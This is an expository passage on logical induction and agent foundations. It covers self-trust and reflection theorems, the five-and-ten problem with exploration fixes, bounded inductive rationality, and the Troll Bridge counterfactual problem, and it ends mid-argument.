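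The sentence about 30 per cent also has a counterpart here. For each day n, let Wₙ be a sentence for which PA proves Wₙ ↔ Pₙ(Wₙ) < 0.3. Then Pₙ(Wₙ) approaches 0.3, and the same holds for any other fraction strictly between 0 and 1. In 2013 the agent gave W a probability of exactly 0.3 and was unsure about an infinitesimal difference. A logical inductor's price for Wₙ on day n is an ordinary fraction, so running the algorithm shows whether it is below 0.3 and therefore whether Wₙ is true. But on day n the price is so close to 0.3 that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on. If it looked more than 30 per cent likely to be below, traders would buy, and if it looked less likely than that, they would sell. Later, when the list of theorems includes the result of the calculation, the price of Wₙ moves towards 0 or 1.

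### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor's prices also come to match the prices it expects to assign later. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, the gap between its price for φₙ on day n and the price it expects φₙ to have on some later day shrinks to zero as n grows. So in the long run, it doesn't price a sentence at 30 cents while expecting the price to be 60 cents next week.

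Expecting one's later probability to equal today's, on average, is weaker than trusting it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner that thinks φ is 50% likely and expects its later probability to be 1 if φ is false and 0 if φ is true. Its expected later probability is 50%, the same as today's, yet it thinks its later self will be wrong in either case.

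One would like to rule this out by requiring that, given a later probability for φ above p, today's probability for φ is at least about p:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

A logical inductor doesn't satisfy this, and shouldn't. Let φ be equivalent to "the later price of φ is below 0.9". If the later price is above 0.9, then φ is false, so today's price for φ conditional on that should be near 0 rather than above 0.9. Someone who knows exactly what their later self will think about a paradoxical sentence can judge it better than the later self can.

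The actual theorem gives today's market only an imprecise view of the later price. Choose a function f for which f(n) is always greater than n and which a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n). Let m = f(n) be the later day, and choose a threshold p and a small width δ. Let g(x) be 0 when x is at most p, rise in a straight line as x goes from p to p + δ, and be 1 from there on. Write Eₙ[X] for the expected value of X according to the prices on day n, and let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. For every efficient sequence of sentences φₙ,

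**Eₙ[1(φₙ) · g(Pₘ(φₙ))] ≳ p · Eₙ[g(Pₘ(φₙ))].**

The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right side only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. In words, today's prices imply that φₙ is true at least a fraction p of the time among the cases in which the later price is above p, with borderline cases counted in part. The threshold and the width may vary from day to day, as long as an efficient program can produce them.

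### An example with a threshold of 0.9

Let p be 0.9 and δ be 0.01. Suppose φ is a claim about the result of a long calculation, and today's price for it is 25 cents. According to today's prices, there is a 20% chance that the price will be 95 cents on day m and an 80% chance that it will be 7.5 cents. (The average is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 25, as it should be.)

Contract A pays $1 if the later price is 91 cents or more, nothing if it is 90 cents or less, and a proportionate amount in between. It costs 20 cents today. Contract B pays the same as A if φ is true, and nothing if φ is false. According to the theorem, B must cost at least about 0.9 × 20 = 18 cents. The price of B divided by the price of A is today's probability for φ given that the later price exceeds 90 cents, so that probability is at least about 0.9. The unconditional probability is only 0.25.

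Suppose instead that B cost only 10 cents. A trader could profit as follows.

1. Today it buys one B for 10 cents and sells nine-tenths of an A for 18 cents, which leaves it 8 cents in hand.
2. On day m it looks at the price x of φ and sells g(x) contracts on φ, for which it receives x · g(x).
3. If φ is true, B pays g(x), which is exactly what the trader owes on the contracts it sold in step 2. If φ is false, B pays nothing and the trader owes nothing on those contracts.
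4. It still owes 0.9 · g(x) on the part of an A that it sold. But g(x) is zero unless x is above 0.9, so the money from step 2 covers this debt.

The trader keeps at least 8 cents whatever happens. It can wait until the list of theorems has settled one round before starting the next, so its possible losses stay bounded. If B were that cheap infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market, so the underpricing must eventually stop.

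The argument also explains the theorem's conditions. An efficient program must be able to calculate f because the trader has to recognise on day m that it has a bet to settle. The threshold must be soft because the rules for traders require the size of the order in step 2 to change continuously with the price. With a sharp threshold, the trader would have to sell a whole contract at every price above 90 cents and none at 90 cents. The soft threshold also deals with the paradoxical sentence. That sentence's later price will be extremely close to 0.9, so contract A is worth almost nothing and the theorem requires almost nothing of B. If we lower the threshold to 0.88, the later price is comfortably above it, and today's conditional price for the sentence is about 0.9, as the theorem requires.

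The theorem doesn't require today's market to predict the later price or how the later market will compute it, so in this respect it satisfies the Vingean principle, at least for beliefs.

### Why Löb's theorem does not stand in the way

In PA, trusting one's own later conclusions would mean proving □φ → φ for every φ, which PA can't do if it is consistent. A logical inductor's trust consists of prices rather than proofs of this kind, and it arrives at those prices because traders could exploit others. People prove the theorem about this trust from outside, assuming that PA is consistent. PA doesn't prove that assumption, so a reasoner confined to PA couldn't simply repeat the proof and adopt the conclusion as a theorem about itself.

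But Löb's proof works for any notion of belief that obeys D1 to D3, so we should check whether high prices obey them. Suppose "believes φ" means that today's price for φ is above 0.99. D1 then requires the reasoner to believe every theorem of PA. In the algorithm described above, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any given day, so D1 fails every day. In the limit, every theorem has price 1, but the results about self-knowledge concern prices on a stated day, and they don't establish D3 for the limiting prices.

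The closest match is to follow a sequence of sentences and compare the price of φₙ on day n with that day's price of a sentence about the first price. D1 and D3 then hold approximately, with errors that shrink to zero, but D3 comes with the margin δₙ, which is positive every day. Armstrong's attempt to repeat Löb's proof with probabilities failed at a similar margin, which here comes from a trader's limited precision. Demanding sharp thresholds would not remove the margin, because sentences like Wₙ make that demand impossible to meet.

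So logical inductors trust their own later reasoning in a precise sense, which an agent that uses PA cannot do. In exchange, they give up certainty and hold only that their later conclusions are probably right.

### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

Philosophers had debated a similar requirement for people since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that he called Reflection. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, gives it roughly as follows: on the supposition that your probabilities tomorrow will be such and such, your probabilities today should be the same. For a single proposition A this amounts to

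P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = x) = x.

Despite the shared name, the 2013 reflection principle is a different requirement, since it concerns what an agent knows about its present probabilities.

Van Fraassen argued for Reflection with a diachronic Dutch book, which Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) describes as a series of acceptable bets, offered at several times, that inflict a sure loss. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that tomorrow you will give A a probability of 0.9, but your probability for A today, conditional on that happening, is only 0.5. You sell a bookie a bet for 50 cents that pays $1 if A is true and is called off unless tomorrow's probability is 0.9. If it is 0.9, you will be willing to buy the bet back for 90 cents, and you lose 40 cents. The bookie also sells you a ticket today for 4 cents that pays 20 cents if tomorrow's probability is 0.9, which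 you consider a fair price. In total, you lose 24 cents if the condition holds and 4 cents if it doesn't. The trader in the example above uses much the same strategy, with contract A as the ticket.

Reflection is a standard that a rational person should meet every day and for exact probabilities. A logical inductor satisfies a version with soft thresholds, and its beliefs can be poor on any number of days, provided that no efficient trader can profit from them without limit. According to Rescorla, some philosophers find Reflection so implausible that they conclude something must be wrong with diachronic Dutch books. If they are right, the self-trust theorem still holds, because it follows mathematically from the definition of a logical inductor. Their objection would bear on whether avoiding exploitation over time is a good definition of sound reasoning.

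Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes Reflection as the rule that agents should treat their future selves as experts or, roughly, that current credence should equal expected future credence. The second formulation is much weaker. The reasoner that expects to believe the opposite of what it finds out satisfies it, even though that reasoner regards its future self as the reverse of an expert.

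According to van Fraassen (1995), most of the well-known objections to Reflection resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him. A person who expects to be drugged tomorrow shouldn't adopt tomorrow's opinions today. Logical inductors don't face this difficulty, because their later prices are assumed to come from the same undamaged program with more time to calculate. The theorem therefore doesn't help a reasoner that has to find out whether its later self is still running that program.

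Spohn restricts the principle to propositions about the world, which excludes propositions about one's own probabilities. He also considers the formal sciences a very different topic that his methods don't cover. The self-trust theorem applies to exactly these cases.

### No dates and no actions

The theorem holds in the limit, and it gives no date by which the shortfall will be small. One can replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense and it will still be a logical inductor, since no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. Garrabrant and his co-authors mention that on day 17 the price of "φ and ψ" might be 12 cents and the price of ψ alone 1 cent, which would make the probability of φ given ψ twelve hundred per cent. (They cap conditional probabilities at 1 to avoid this.)

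No computable function gives, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. If one existed, we could decide whether PA proves any given sentence by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof. The other would look for a margin ε and a day, later than the one the function gives, on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If PA proves the sentence, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If PA doesn't prove it, the limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide what PA proves. Particular kinds of sentence might still have useful bounds. "Logical Induction" leaves the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem, and calls its algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

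The theorem also doesn't cover how an agent should act. A logical inductor assigns prices to sentences, but it has no goal and doesn't choose which sentences to think about. To approve a successor, an agent would have to expect the successor to choose well, and accurate beliefs don't guarantee that. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent that took the $5 had proved only true sentences about its options. Two further questions are whether an agent that acts on these prices chooses well and whether it would endorse its later self's choices. Demski and colleagues treat the second as a tiling problem for agents that maximise expected utility.

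## Five-and-ten returns for logical inductors, 2017

A logical inductor prices sentences about any program, including an agent that consults its prices. The simplest such agent takes the action with the higher conditional expectation. It doesn't search for proofs about itself, so the five-and-ten argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that this agent may still take the $5 every day forever.

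### The rich trader

On day n the agent Aₙ reads the day's prices and returns 5 or 10. Its utility Uₙ is a tenth of the number it returns, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1.

```
A_n:  if E_n[U_n | A_n = 5] > E_n[U_n | A_n = 10], return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

The expectation of Uₙ given that the agent takes the $10 is a ratio of two prices. The numerator is the price of a contract that pays Uₙ if the agent takes the $10 and nothing otherwise. The denominator is the price of a contract that pays $1 if the agent takes the $10. If the ratio is 0.6, a trader can bet that it is too high by selling one contract of the first kind and buying six-tenths of a contract of the second, at no net cost. If the agent takes the $10, the trader owes $1 and receives 60 cents. If the agent takes the $5, neither contract pays anything and the bet is void.

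Garrabrant builds a logical inductor in nearly the usual way, except that one trader starts with most of the money. Every day this trader bets until the expected utility is about 0.5 given the $5 and about 0 given the $10. The agent compares the two and takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them, and its bets about the $10 are void. The next day it has as much money as before and does the same again. The other traders are too poor to move the ratios. (This assumes that the market learns what the agent did before the next day's trading. If it takes longer, the trader can use the trick on days that are far enough apart.)

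The market still meets the definition of a logical inductor, because a trader that bet on the true value of the $10 would have its bets voided too and so could never profit.

"If Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" is an easy theorem, so its price approaches $1, but this doesn't prevent a low expected utility given that the agent takes the $10. Suppose that on some day "Aₙ = 10" costs a tenth of a cent, and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" accounts for nearly all of it. The theorem then costs about 99.9 cents, yet the expected utility given the $10 is close to zero. As the days pass, the price of "Aₙ = 10" shrinks and the price of the theorem gets closer to $1, but the rich trader still sets the ratio of the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" to the price of "Aₙ = 10".

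Löb's theorem plays no part in this, and the outcome isn't inevitable. Another logical inductor, with its money spread differently among its traders, could lead the same agent to take the $10. The agent gets no evidence about an action it doesn't take, which Garrabrant regards as the same problem that produces spurious counterfactuals in proof-based agents. In both cases the agent avoids the $10 because it assigns it a low value, and that value is never corrected because the agent avoids the $10. But the proof-based agent's statement about the $10 is true, if useless, whereas the rich trader's bet is wrong and is never settled.

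A commenter asked whether one dominant trader is representative of what goes wrong. Sam Eisenstat replied that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case, an adversarial trader with enough money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called the question difficult.

Garrabrant's later talk, *What Would I Do?*, gives a similar example in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. An agent of this kind may go right forever. A participant pointed out that people assume the world follows simple rules, so they can often judge actions they have never tried. A trader in a logical inductor can extrapolate in the same way, but it earns nothing by being right about an action the agent never takes.

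### Taking the other bill now and then

Garrabrant considers a fix called exploration, in which the agent takes each action now and then, with small probability ε, to learn what it does. He adds two lines to the program:

```
A_n:  if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, return 5
      if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, return 10
      if E_n[U_n | A_n = 5] > E_n[U_n | A_n = 10], return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

The agent doesn't need random numbers to explore. If it took the $10 every day, the price of "Aₙ = 5" would fall below ε, and the first line would make it take the $5. If it took the $5 too often, the price would rise and the first line would stop applying. So the price settles near ε, and no efficient trader can foresee the days when the agent explores. The same is true of the sentence in the last section that is true exactly when its price is below 30 cents, whose truth no efficient trader can foresee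 either.

If the rich trader keeps the agent on the $5, the agent still explores the $10 on about an ε share of days, and on each of these days the trader loses its bets against the $10. The trader eventually runs out of money, the expected utility given the $10 rises to about 1, and the agent takes the $10 on all but about an ε share of days. Garrabrant's exact claim is slightly weaker, since he does not rule out long runs of $5 choices. He claims that the share of days on which the agent takes the $5 keeps returning to about ε or less.

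Exploration resembles the chicken rule, with near-certainty in place of proof. But if PA is sound, the agent never has to carry out the chicken rule, because the threat is enough to prevent the harmful proofs, whereas exploration works only if the agent actually explores. A commenter suggested giving money to traders that would keep the market's probability of every action above ε. Eisenstat answered that the bad trader loses money only when the agent takes the action, whatever probability the market assigns to it.

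An agent that makes many decisions and takes a terrible action in an ε share of them may meet disaster, so ideally ε would shrink over time. *Density Zero Exploration*, a post that credits the idea to Garrabrant, explains how to do this. If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n, the probabilities have a finite sum, and a rich enough trader can outlast the few explorations that occur. The probabilities 1/n also shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so a trader that lies every day goes bankrupt. A trader could still lie only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the exploration probabilities on those days have a finite sum.

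The post solves this by giving a positive weight p(X) to every set X of days that an efficient program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. On the kth day in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. These probabilities sum to infinity on every such set, yet the overall probability of exploring goes to zero. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* objected that the argument might fail if news of whether the agent had explored came slowly. Its author later withdrew the objection for delays that a program can compute efficiently.

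No exploration schedule helps with actions that can't be undone. If an action would permanently destroy everything of value, the agent must never take it, but the method requires the agent to take every action infinitely often. In the talk, Garrabrant agreed that the exploration rule was "awful", though he also called it the best available answer to spurious counterfactuals.

### Being predicted to take the $5

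Garrabrant considers another cost more serious. An exploring agent can take an action because it looks best or because the exploration rule applies, and the consequences may differ. He shows this by changing the utility to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still gets a little more for taking the $10, but much more for being expected to take the $5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with the market as a predictor that has exactly the same information as the agent. With ε = 0.01, the utilities are as follows.

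| What the agent usually does | Market's probability of the $5 | Utility if it takes the $5 | Utility if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Takes the $5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |

An agent that nearly always takes the $5 does almost ten times as well as one that nearly always takes the $10, but it can't keep this up. On the rare days when it explores the $10, the market hasn't predicted the exploration, so the large reward is still there and the agent gets 0.109 instead of 0.104. The market learns to expect higher utility from the $10, and the agent switches to it. The market's probability of the $5 then falls to about 0.01, and the large reward disappears. Exploring the $5 doesn't restore the reward, because the market doesn't predict that exploration either.

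This agent chooses by conditional expectation, as evidential decision theory recommends, but it takes the $10, which a causal decision theorist would approve of. Its exploration is independent of the prediction, so it works like an experiment that varies the action and holds the prediction fixed. Garrabrant counts taking the $10 as a failure because the agent misses a reward it could have had by behaving differently.

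The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both cooperate at first. The opponent can't predict the agent's exploratory defections, so it cooperates on those days, and defecting gives the agent a better outcome. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects too. The agent still treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own. A much more powerful predictor would remove this particular difficulty, since it could foresee when the agent would explore and would reward it for exploring the $5.

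### Is the approximation at fault?

In reply to Garrabrant's post, Slepnev wrote that agents with a halting oracle don't need a chicken rule, because they can search for the best outcome first. He concluded that the first obstacle seemed to come from the approximation and not from what it approximates. Eisenstat agreed that provability can solve this instance. His remedy is to make the prices satisfy the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day, and to give probability 1 to whatever PA has already proved. A market *respects logic* if it gives probability 1 to what has been proved and 0 to what has been refuted.

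In such a market, "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" has a price of exactly $1 once its short proof is on the list, however much money the rich trader has. "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" then has a price of $0, so the expected utility given that the agent takes the $10 is 1, provided that "Aₙ = 10" has a price above $0.

Eisenstat added that five-and-ten was only an illustration. The intended cases are those where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action leads to and must generalise from experience. For instance, the payoff might depend on a calculation that is too long to finish. Respecting logic doesn't determine the ratio in these cases, so the rich trader can again choose it. Eisenstat thought this was a different kind of problem from the one oracle agents solve and would need new ideas. So Slepnev's diagnosis is right about the example but doesn't cover the intended cases.

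Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, suggested changing the traders instead. Each trader receives a possible action as input and predicts what would happen if the agent took it. The market scores the traders on their predictions for the action the agent actually took. Benson-Tilsen thought this would probably still produce spurious counterfactuals. As before, a trader can be accurate about the $5 and wrong about the $10 without losing money.

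### Promises that the agent has to test

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give up estimating what the rejected option would have yielded. In each round their agent picks an option and states an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will get. The theory defines a reward only for the option that the agent takes. Advice comes from hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements:

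- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record in those tests, which is the total reward minus the total promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which it outbids the agent's estimate.

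In this version of five-and-ten, taking the $5 earns a reward of 0.5 and taking the $10 earns 1. One hypothesis recommends the $10 and estimates a reward of 1. This estimate is correct whenever the agent tests it, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero. The agent can therefore estimate less than 1 only finitely often. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

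The rich trader claims that taking the $10 yields 0. A hypothesis can make the same claim by recommending the $10 and promising 0, but the agent has no reason to act on it. A claim influences the agent only by promising more than the agent already expects, and the agent then has to try the option, so claiming that an option is bad no longer keeps the agent from trying it.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids its promised reward or its wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up to infinity over time, although the total paid out per round shrinks to zero. Suppose a rich hypothesis recommends the $5 and promises 0.5. The poor hypothesis that recommends the $10 eventually saves more than 0.5 from its allowance and outbids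 the rich one. It receives a reward of 1 and can afford to bid its full promise from then on.

The method also works when no proof is available. Suppose one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π in round t, and the other pays a known amount. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, it learns to take the digit when the known amount is below one half and to refuse it when the amount is above. Eisenstat said that cases like these would need new ideas.

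The agent also doesn't need to know the value of an option that it rejects. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between an option that pays 0.5 and one that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always knew both values and took the better one would contradict itself, because whichever option it chose, the other would be worth more. Their agent learns to take the 0.5 nearly always, and doesn't count it as an error that the other option would have paid 1.

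They had considered an agent that maximises expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities. They write that this fails for the reason Garrabrant gave, and that choosing partly at random would solve the problem. But they don't want a theory of rationality to require randomness, and they object to minimising regret, a common standard that goes with it. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have earned. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes the first option with probability p earns 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4 on average and has a regret of p²/4. Always taking the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while never taking it earns 0.25 with no regret, so minimising regret leads the agent to the lower reward.

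A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because one box reliably pays the million. This doesn't carry over to Garrabrant's variant, where the predictor can fail to foresee the agent's choice. Suppose the agent nearly always takes the $5 and earns 0.104. It must then test a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 0.108. If the market doesn't foresee the tests, each yields 0.109, so the hypothesis keeps its promise and the agent has to follow it. If the market does foresee them, they yield about 0.01 and the hypothesis fails. Oesterheld and colleagues use this second case to prove that two of their agents can learn to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In their proof, whenever one player tests a hypothesis, the other plays its most damaging move in the same round.

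Testing has some of the same drawbacks as exploration. A hypothesis that makes a tempting promise about a disastrous action will eventually be able to get a trial. The theory considers only the current round's reward, so later damage doesn't count. Its guarantees, like those for logical inductors, hold only in the long run.

### Probabilities for one's own choice

Garrabrant's exploring agent consults a probability for its own action before it acts. Several philosophers deny that a deliberating agent should have such a probability. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends this view with an argument about bets.

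1. Suppose you can choose a or b, and you prefer a. Somebody offers you a bet that pays $1 if you choose a.
2. You should be willing to pay any price up to $1, since you can take the bet and then choose a.
3. If your betting rate is your probability, you are certain that you will choose a.
4. But then b is no longer a serious possibility for you. Your only option is the one you should take, and a theory of choice has nothing left to say.

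Levi concludes that one shouldn't assign probabilities to one's own options while choosing among them. He calls such probabilities useless for deliberation, though not incoherent. Wlodek Rabinowicz had criticised this argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). According to Levi, one of Rabinowicz's objections was that being willing to bet on a and then do a doesn't show that one would accept the bet on its own. Levi answers that a bet considered on its own belongs to a situation where one isn't deliberating, and he accepts probabilities there.

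Most traders in a logical inductor are in that situation, because they bet on what the agent will do but cannot control it. The rich trader, however, can make the agent take the $5 by setting the ratios. It could therefore buy contracts on "Aₙ = 5" at any price below $1 and be sure of a profit, and the price would go to $1, as in Levi's argument. The exploration rule prevents this by making the agent take the $10 when the price gets too close to $1.

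Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, argues that we can have probabilities for our own options, partly because we are uncertain while we deliberate about what we will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that beliefs often lapse while we are revising them. They describe a detective who was 75% confident of a suspect's guilt at lunch and is now thinking through new evidence. She is still uncertain, but it would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%. They think much of the dispute is about words, since one could keep the old number as a record and call it her credence. On this account, the day's price for "Aₙ = 5" resembles such a record, because the market sets it before the agent's program has finished choosing.

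An agent that divides by these numbers has a problem if one of them is zero. Levi allows that an option may have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility, just as an endless series of fair coin tosses might never settle at half heads. The expectation conditional on that option is then 0/0. In 2014, under a post by cousin_it (Slepnev), Demski pointed out that the chicken rule would help an evidential decision theorist by keeping the probability of every action above zero. The rich trader shows that a positive probability isn't enough, because the ratio can be defined but wrong every day.

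## Troll Bridge, 2015 to 2019

### A conjecture about short proofs

The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs by making it take any action it proves it won't take. The rule doesn't explain which consequences of an untaken action are the real ones. Researchers at a MIRI workshop thought that proof length might. In five-and-ten, a short proof from the universe's code establishes that taking the $10 yields 10, while the spurious proof that it yields 0 has to go through the agent's own search. Garrabrant wrote up the idea as an informal conjecture. If PA has a proof of φ → ψ, and any proof of φ → ¬ψ is much longer, then ψ is what would have happened if φ had been true. After many failed attempts to find a counterexample, the participants began to call the idea the trolljecture.

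Eisenstat (2015), in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, then found one. His example is a version of five-and-ten in which the better payoff depends on whether PA is consistent:

```
U():  if A() = 1:
          if PA is consistent, return 10
          otherwise, return 0
      otherwise, return 5

A():  if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
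      otherwise, return 2
```

The agent looks for only one proof because action 2 clearly yields 5. PA proves that action 1 yields 0, as follows.

1. Suppose that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0. Let T be PA with this supposition as an extra axiom, and reason in T.
2. By the code of U, PA is consistent.
3. By the code of A, the search succeeded, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10". PA can check that the search succeeds, so it also proves A() = 1, and therefore U() = 10.
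4. Since PA is consistent and proves both A() = 1 and U() = 10, it does not prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0".
5. This means that adding the supposition in step 1 to PA produces no contradiction. So T proves that T is consistent.
6. By Gödel's second theorem, T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means that PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0".

PA doesn't prove the opposite implication, because it can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, the search would succeed, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Only one of the two implications has a proof, so the conjecture implies that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. It also implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

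Eisenstat thinks both conclusions are wrong. PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so action 1 would yield 10. Someone less sure that PA is consistent might divide their probability between 0 and 10, but it would be strange to be certain of 0. Eisenstat traces the mistake to step 3, which reasons from the agent's action back to the proof search that caused it. The inference is valid, but we don't work out an action's consequences that way. In Pearl's graphs, we can cut the links between an action and its causes, but Eisenstat knew of no equivalent for proofs.

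The conjecture compares proof lengths, but in this example one of the proofs doesn't exist, so Eisenstat adds a variant where both do. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters, the proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only like the logarithm of n. PA now also proves that action 1 yields 10, because it can check the whole finite search, prove that the agent takes action 2, and then derive any claim about what action 1 yields. But this second proof must be longer than n characters, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. The shorter proof is therefore still the one that gives 0. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes an attempt to save the conjecture with a notion of distance based on proof lengths, and adds in an update that Eisenstat refuted that version too.

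### The troll and the proof

Eisenstat's example was hard to follow as bare mathematics. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski (2019) presents it with a story, which he believes is due to Benson-Tilsen, and credits Eisenstat with the results. An agent wants to cross a stream. Wading is worth 0, and crossing safely by a bridge is worth 10. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, an outcome worth −10, if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason". In the first version of the problem, the dumb reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

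```
U():  if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return −10
      if A() = cross, return 10
      otherwise, return 0

A():  if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", return cross
      if PA proves "A() = wade → U() = 10", return wade
      if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0", return cross
      if PA proves "A() = wade → U() = 0", return wade
      otherwise, return wade
```

This agent searches from the best outcome down, like the agent that always took the $10 in five-and-ten, so it has an implicit chicken rule. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then the utility is −10". We reason in PA.

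1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0. Crossing never yields 0, so a proof of the second kind would also give a proof that the agent doesn't cross, and from that PA could prove that crossing yields 10. In both cases, then, PA proves that crossing yields 10.
3. The agent looks for this proof first. PA can check that the proof exists, so PA proves that the agent crosses, and therefore that the utility is 10.
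4. PA also proves C, so it proves that the utility is −10. Hence PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. Steps 1 to 5 show that if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

The agent finds this proof and the easy proof that wading yields 0. If PA is consistent, it finds no proof that crossing yields 10, so it wades.

Demski's version applies Löb's theorem under the supposition that the agent crosses. A reader objected that this isn't valid in general. For instance, the consistency of PA can be written as □⊥ → ⊥. If we could apply Löb's theorem under the supposition that PA is consistent, we would get ⊥, and PA would refute its own consistency. The steps above avoid this problem because we discharge both suppositions before using the theorem.

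The proof differs from the spurious proofs of five-and-ten in one respect. There, PA proved that the agent would leave the $10, so any statement about the consequences of taking it followed. Here, PA doesn't prove that the agent will wade, because the agent's code makes it cross if PA is inconsistent, and PA can't rule that out. The chicken rule works as intended, but PA still proves that crossing has the bad consequence.

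### Is the agent wrong to refuse?

Wading is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA doesn't prove its own consistency. Demski accepts the choice but objects to the reasoning behind it. The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, though one would expect it to be unsure. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

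One reader thought the reasoning looked sane when put differently. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved my own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge will blow up, and I should not cross.

Demski answers that we shouldn't evaluate an action by reasoning "if I did that, I would have to be insane". In his chess example, you can force checkmate in four moves by first putting your queen in danger. But you reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so you decide against the sacrifice. The reader replied that this can be sensible, since someone whose skill varies from day to day should be careful with moves that appeal to them on bad days. Demski conceded that if you have independent grounds for thinking that only a bad player makes this move,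 then making it is evidence about how you will play the rest of the game. He still objects to the circular case, in which the move looks bad only because you would play badly after it, and you would play badly only because you had made a bad move.

Another reader argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its action would cause. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he meant to show, because the agent uses the observer's conditional to make its decision.

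Others defended the agent outright, arguing that if its code implies that it won't do something and it does it anyway, it has made PA inconsistent. They said a ball that both stopped and kept rolling would do the same, and somebody who reasons in PA can't assume that this will never happen. Demski answered that PA does prove that the ball won't both stop and not stop. But PA doesn't prove the coded statement that no proof of a contradiction exists, so an agent that uses PA can be sure that the world is consistent while doubting that PA is. He has no direct objection to the idea that an agent could control PA's consistency, but he finds it absurd to be certain of an explosion when that certainty is, in a sense, its own justification. He calls the question of control the crux of whether the example counts against proof-based agents. An agent that needs proof should stay off the bridge whichever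 side is right, so the question seems hard to settle with this example, and an agent that can take risks makes a better test.

### An agent that can take risks

Suppose that the agent has a probability distribution P that respects logic from the start, for everything PA refutes, and gives a positive probability to everything else. Demski gives the agent a version of the chicken rule that uses probabilities:

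```
A():  if P(A() = cross) = 0, return cross
      if P(A() = wade) = 0, return wade
      if E[U | A() = cross] > E[U | A() = wade], return cross
      otherwise, return wade
```

The first two lines guarantee that the agent never has to divide by zero. When neither applies, the agent chooses by conditional expectation. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first line, and otherwise lets the agent pass. The payoffs are unchanged, and C is still the sentence "if the agent crosses, then the utility is −10". We again reason in PA.

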